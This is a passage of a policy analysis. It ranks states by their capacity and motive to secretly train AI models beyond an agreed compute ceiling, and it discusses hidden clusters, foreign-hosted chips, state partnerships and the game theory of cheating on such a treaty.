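**The Gulf states** have money, energy and ambition. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes large projects by state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* finds that these governments want to develop advanced AI themselves, not just invest in it or buy it. They don't have enough developers of their own, or enough chips that the United States doesn't track. Nearly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, who can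 take what they know home with them.

**Israel** has skilled engineers and long experience with secrecy. In the 1960s it hid an underground plutonium plant at Dimona from visiting American inspectors. But it would struggle to hide a 200 MW load because the country is small and its power grid is isolated. It also gets most of its chips from American companies with large offices there.

**The United Kingdom** has excellent researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind in London, but it lacks the chips and power for a hidden site. A site with 100,000 H100e would take 83% of the British total in the vendor's list and need about twice the 99 MW listed for all British clusters.

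**France** has enough electricity for the cluster. In 2024 it exported a net 89 terawatt-hours, more than 50 times what the cluster would use in a year. It also has a domestic developer, Mistral, and a nuclear weapons establishment with guarded sites. But it would need chips that American sellers and its European partners couldn't trace.

**India** has a large pool of engineers and some experience of hiding things from satellites. Crews worked largely at night to prepare for its 1998 nuclear tests, and American intelligence missed the preparations. But India lacks people who have trained frontier models and a large stock of chips.

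**Japan** could buy the chips and makes many of the materials that chip factories need. But it imports most of its fuel and has few secret institutions that could house such a program. Its free press would make exposure likely, and exposure would put at risk the American protection it depends on.

**South Korea** is the strongest of the American allies on hardware. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung can also make advanced processors. South Korea is less well placed to keep a secret. In 2004 the government told the International Atomic Energy Agency that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. That shows a democracy can hide a small experiment, but a large cluster would involve far more people and equipment.

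**North Korea** can keep almost anything secret at home, and it has shown that it will cheat on a treaty by joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and later producing plutonium in secret. But it lacks nearly everything else it would need. The cluster would use about 6% of the country's electricity, and the state would have to smuggle in every chip and train most of its developers.

### Chips abroad and secret partners

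A state can keep its chips abroad. Carnegie notes that Gulf governments are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers, so large clusters in the Emirates or Saudi Arabia may belong to American companies. If one country declares the chips its companies own and another declares the chips on its soil, a cluster in Abu Dhabi could appear on both lists or on neither. An agreement would need to record each chip's owner and location.

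Hosting chips abroad gives both the owner and the host a way to cheat. The owner could run a banned job at a foreign site that its own inspectors never visit, especially if the host hasn't joined the agreement. The host could seize the chips, but that would be an open violation because the owner would know immediately.

Two states could instead work together, each supplying what the other lacks. China might send chips and engineers to a closed site in Russia, which would supply power and guards. If Russia had stayed out of the agreement, inspectors would have no right to visit the site. In a similar case, American officials concluded that North Korea had helped Syria build its secret nuclear reactor at Al Kibar.

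A partner also adds people who could reveal the program. In the earlier example with independent signals, a program had a 62% chance of staying hidden for a year. If a second state added its own 15% risk from informants and 10% risk from interception, that chance would fall to 48%. The partner would probably also want a copy of the model, and could threaten to expose the program if it didn't get one. A partnership makes most sense for a state that can't pass the chip test alone, such as Russia. China could mostly solve its chip problem at home, so it would have less reason to take on such a large risk.

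### Would a government that signs want to cheat?

The critic who favored dismantling the chip industry thinks the United States and China probably wouldn't attempt a secret program, because governments frightened enough to accept such a drastic agreement would have little reason to build superintelligence.

Another participant in the same discussion replied that the game theory doesn't work that way. Suppose one state secretly trains a model one step above the ceiling. It gains an advantage worth $g$, its rival loses $\ell$ by falling behind, and the added danger costs each of them $h$. Cheating pays for the state if $g$ is greater than $h$, but the two states together are worse off if $g$ is less than $\ell + 2h$. Each is therefore tempted to do something that harms both of them whenever

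$$h < g < \ell + 2h$$

The argument from fear depends on $h$ being greater than $g$. But frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, and the first step above a lower ceiling is less dangerous, so $h$ falls and the temptation to cheat returns. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honor even when cheating would pay. The other participant accepted this but pointed out that honor is a separate reason from fear. Whether states respect the ceiling therefore depends on honor and transparency, since fear only determines how low they set it.

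The reply is convincing for small violations. A government terrified of superintelligence could still want a cyber model slightly better than its rival's. The reply is less convincing for a long secret program aimed at superintelligence, because $h$ grows with every step and a lower ceiling does not make the final steps safer.

A government that thinks the main danger is AI escaping human control has a reason to stop, but the same level of fear is a reason to keep a secret program as insurance if it thinks the main danger is a rival getting decisive AI first. *5 Plan A Scenarios* similarly expects governments that want superintelligence for strategic purposes to face temptations to cheat. A cautious government might begin by hiding chips without training anything, but a rival that found them would hardly believe that no training had taken place.

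According to AI Frontiers, the advantage a state hopes to gain by cheating would be small, because unemployment, terrorism and rogue agents would threaten both countries whichever one built the AI, and because the methods of any developer that raced ahead would soon leak to its rival. Leaks would weaken the case for cheating only if they happened before the state had used its lead, and a government confident in its own security wouldn't expect that.

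The public record of 2026 contains little sign of the fear that the first argument depends on. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is weak evidence of shared alarm about superintelligence. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese statement calls the same talks an AI dialogue. At the September summit, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

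In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, but he also said that the rivalry will continue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that leads in compute would give up more than its rival by accepting a limit, so it may be more tempted to protect its lead in secret.

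Beijing sounds more cautious. It called the dialogue with the US an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xiao of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. Neither statement amounts to support for a ceiling.

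Observers disagree about what China wants from AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, describes a strategy of open models and rapid use across the economy, while American laboratories invest in enormous computing clusters. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the approach "fast follow" and argues that Beijing would accept being one or two years behind. A country content with that would have less reason to risk a secret frontier program. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), by contrast, argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants state-controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. It cites Xi's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

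Both readings could be right. China can follow American developers as long as they keep publishing and selling better models. Under an agreed limit, China would have nobody to follow and would have to choose between stopping and continuing alone.

On balance, the statements fit the argument from temptation better than the argument from fear. They are weak evidence, though, because neither government has accepted a ceiling, and something would have to change before either did. If a disaster frightened both leaders into signing, fear might restrain them after all, but a government that signed to get chips or trade concessions would still have its old motives.

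### Two rankings

The table ranks states by their capacity to train a model past the ceiling and keep the work hidden, regardless of whether they want to. States in the same row are too close to rank against each other.

| Rank | Ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP | Ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | China, United States |
| 2 | United States | Russia, Israel, France, United Kingdom, India, South Korea, Japan, Gulf states |
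| 3 | South Korea, France, Gulf states | North Korea |
| 4 | Japan, United Kingdom, India, Israel, Russia | |
| 5 | North Korea | |

At the high ceiling, the gap between the top two states and the rest is fairly certain, because no other state has both the chips and many experienced developers. China's place above the United States is much less certain, because it depends on whether American secrecy is as weak as the past suggests and whether China can spare up to a twentieth of its chips. One large chip purchase could change the order of the states below them.

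A cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the low ceiling in 29 days. It would need about 2 MW of power and servers worth roughly $40 million. Even Britain could hide that many chips by setting aside less than 1% of its stock, and a few dozen engineers could train the model using published methods. North Korea would have to smuggle in the chips, but it could afford them, since hackers working for it stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

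The second ranking asks which states would be most likely to try if they had accepted the ceiling.

| Rank | Ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP | Ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | China, United States | North Korea, Russia |
| 2 | Russia, Israel | China, United States, Israel |
| 3 | Gulf states, France, India, North Korea | Gulf states, France, India |
| 4 | United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea | United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea |

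This ranking is mostly guesswork. The United States and China come first under a high ceiling because they have the most to gain and a realistic chance of success, but the public record doesn't show which is more likely to cheat. Russia and North Korea have motives at least as strong, but the size of the cluster they would need holds them back, and a low ceiling would remove that obstacle.

The two great powers move down a row for a different reason. A model trained with slightly more than $10^{24}$ FLOP would be worse than ones they already have, so they would gain little from it. They would be more likely to train an existing model further or attempt a much larger run. Britain, Japan and South Korea stay at the bottom under both ceilings because they depend on the United States for chips and, to varying degrees, for their defense.

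If the ceiling were $10^{27}$ FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on two countries and on exports to perhaps half a dozen others. Lowering it to $10^{24}$ would force them to look for a few racks of servers in every country on the list and in many countries not on it.
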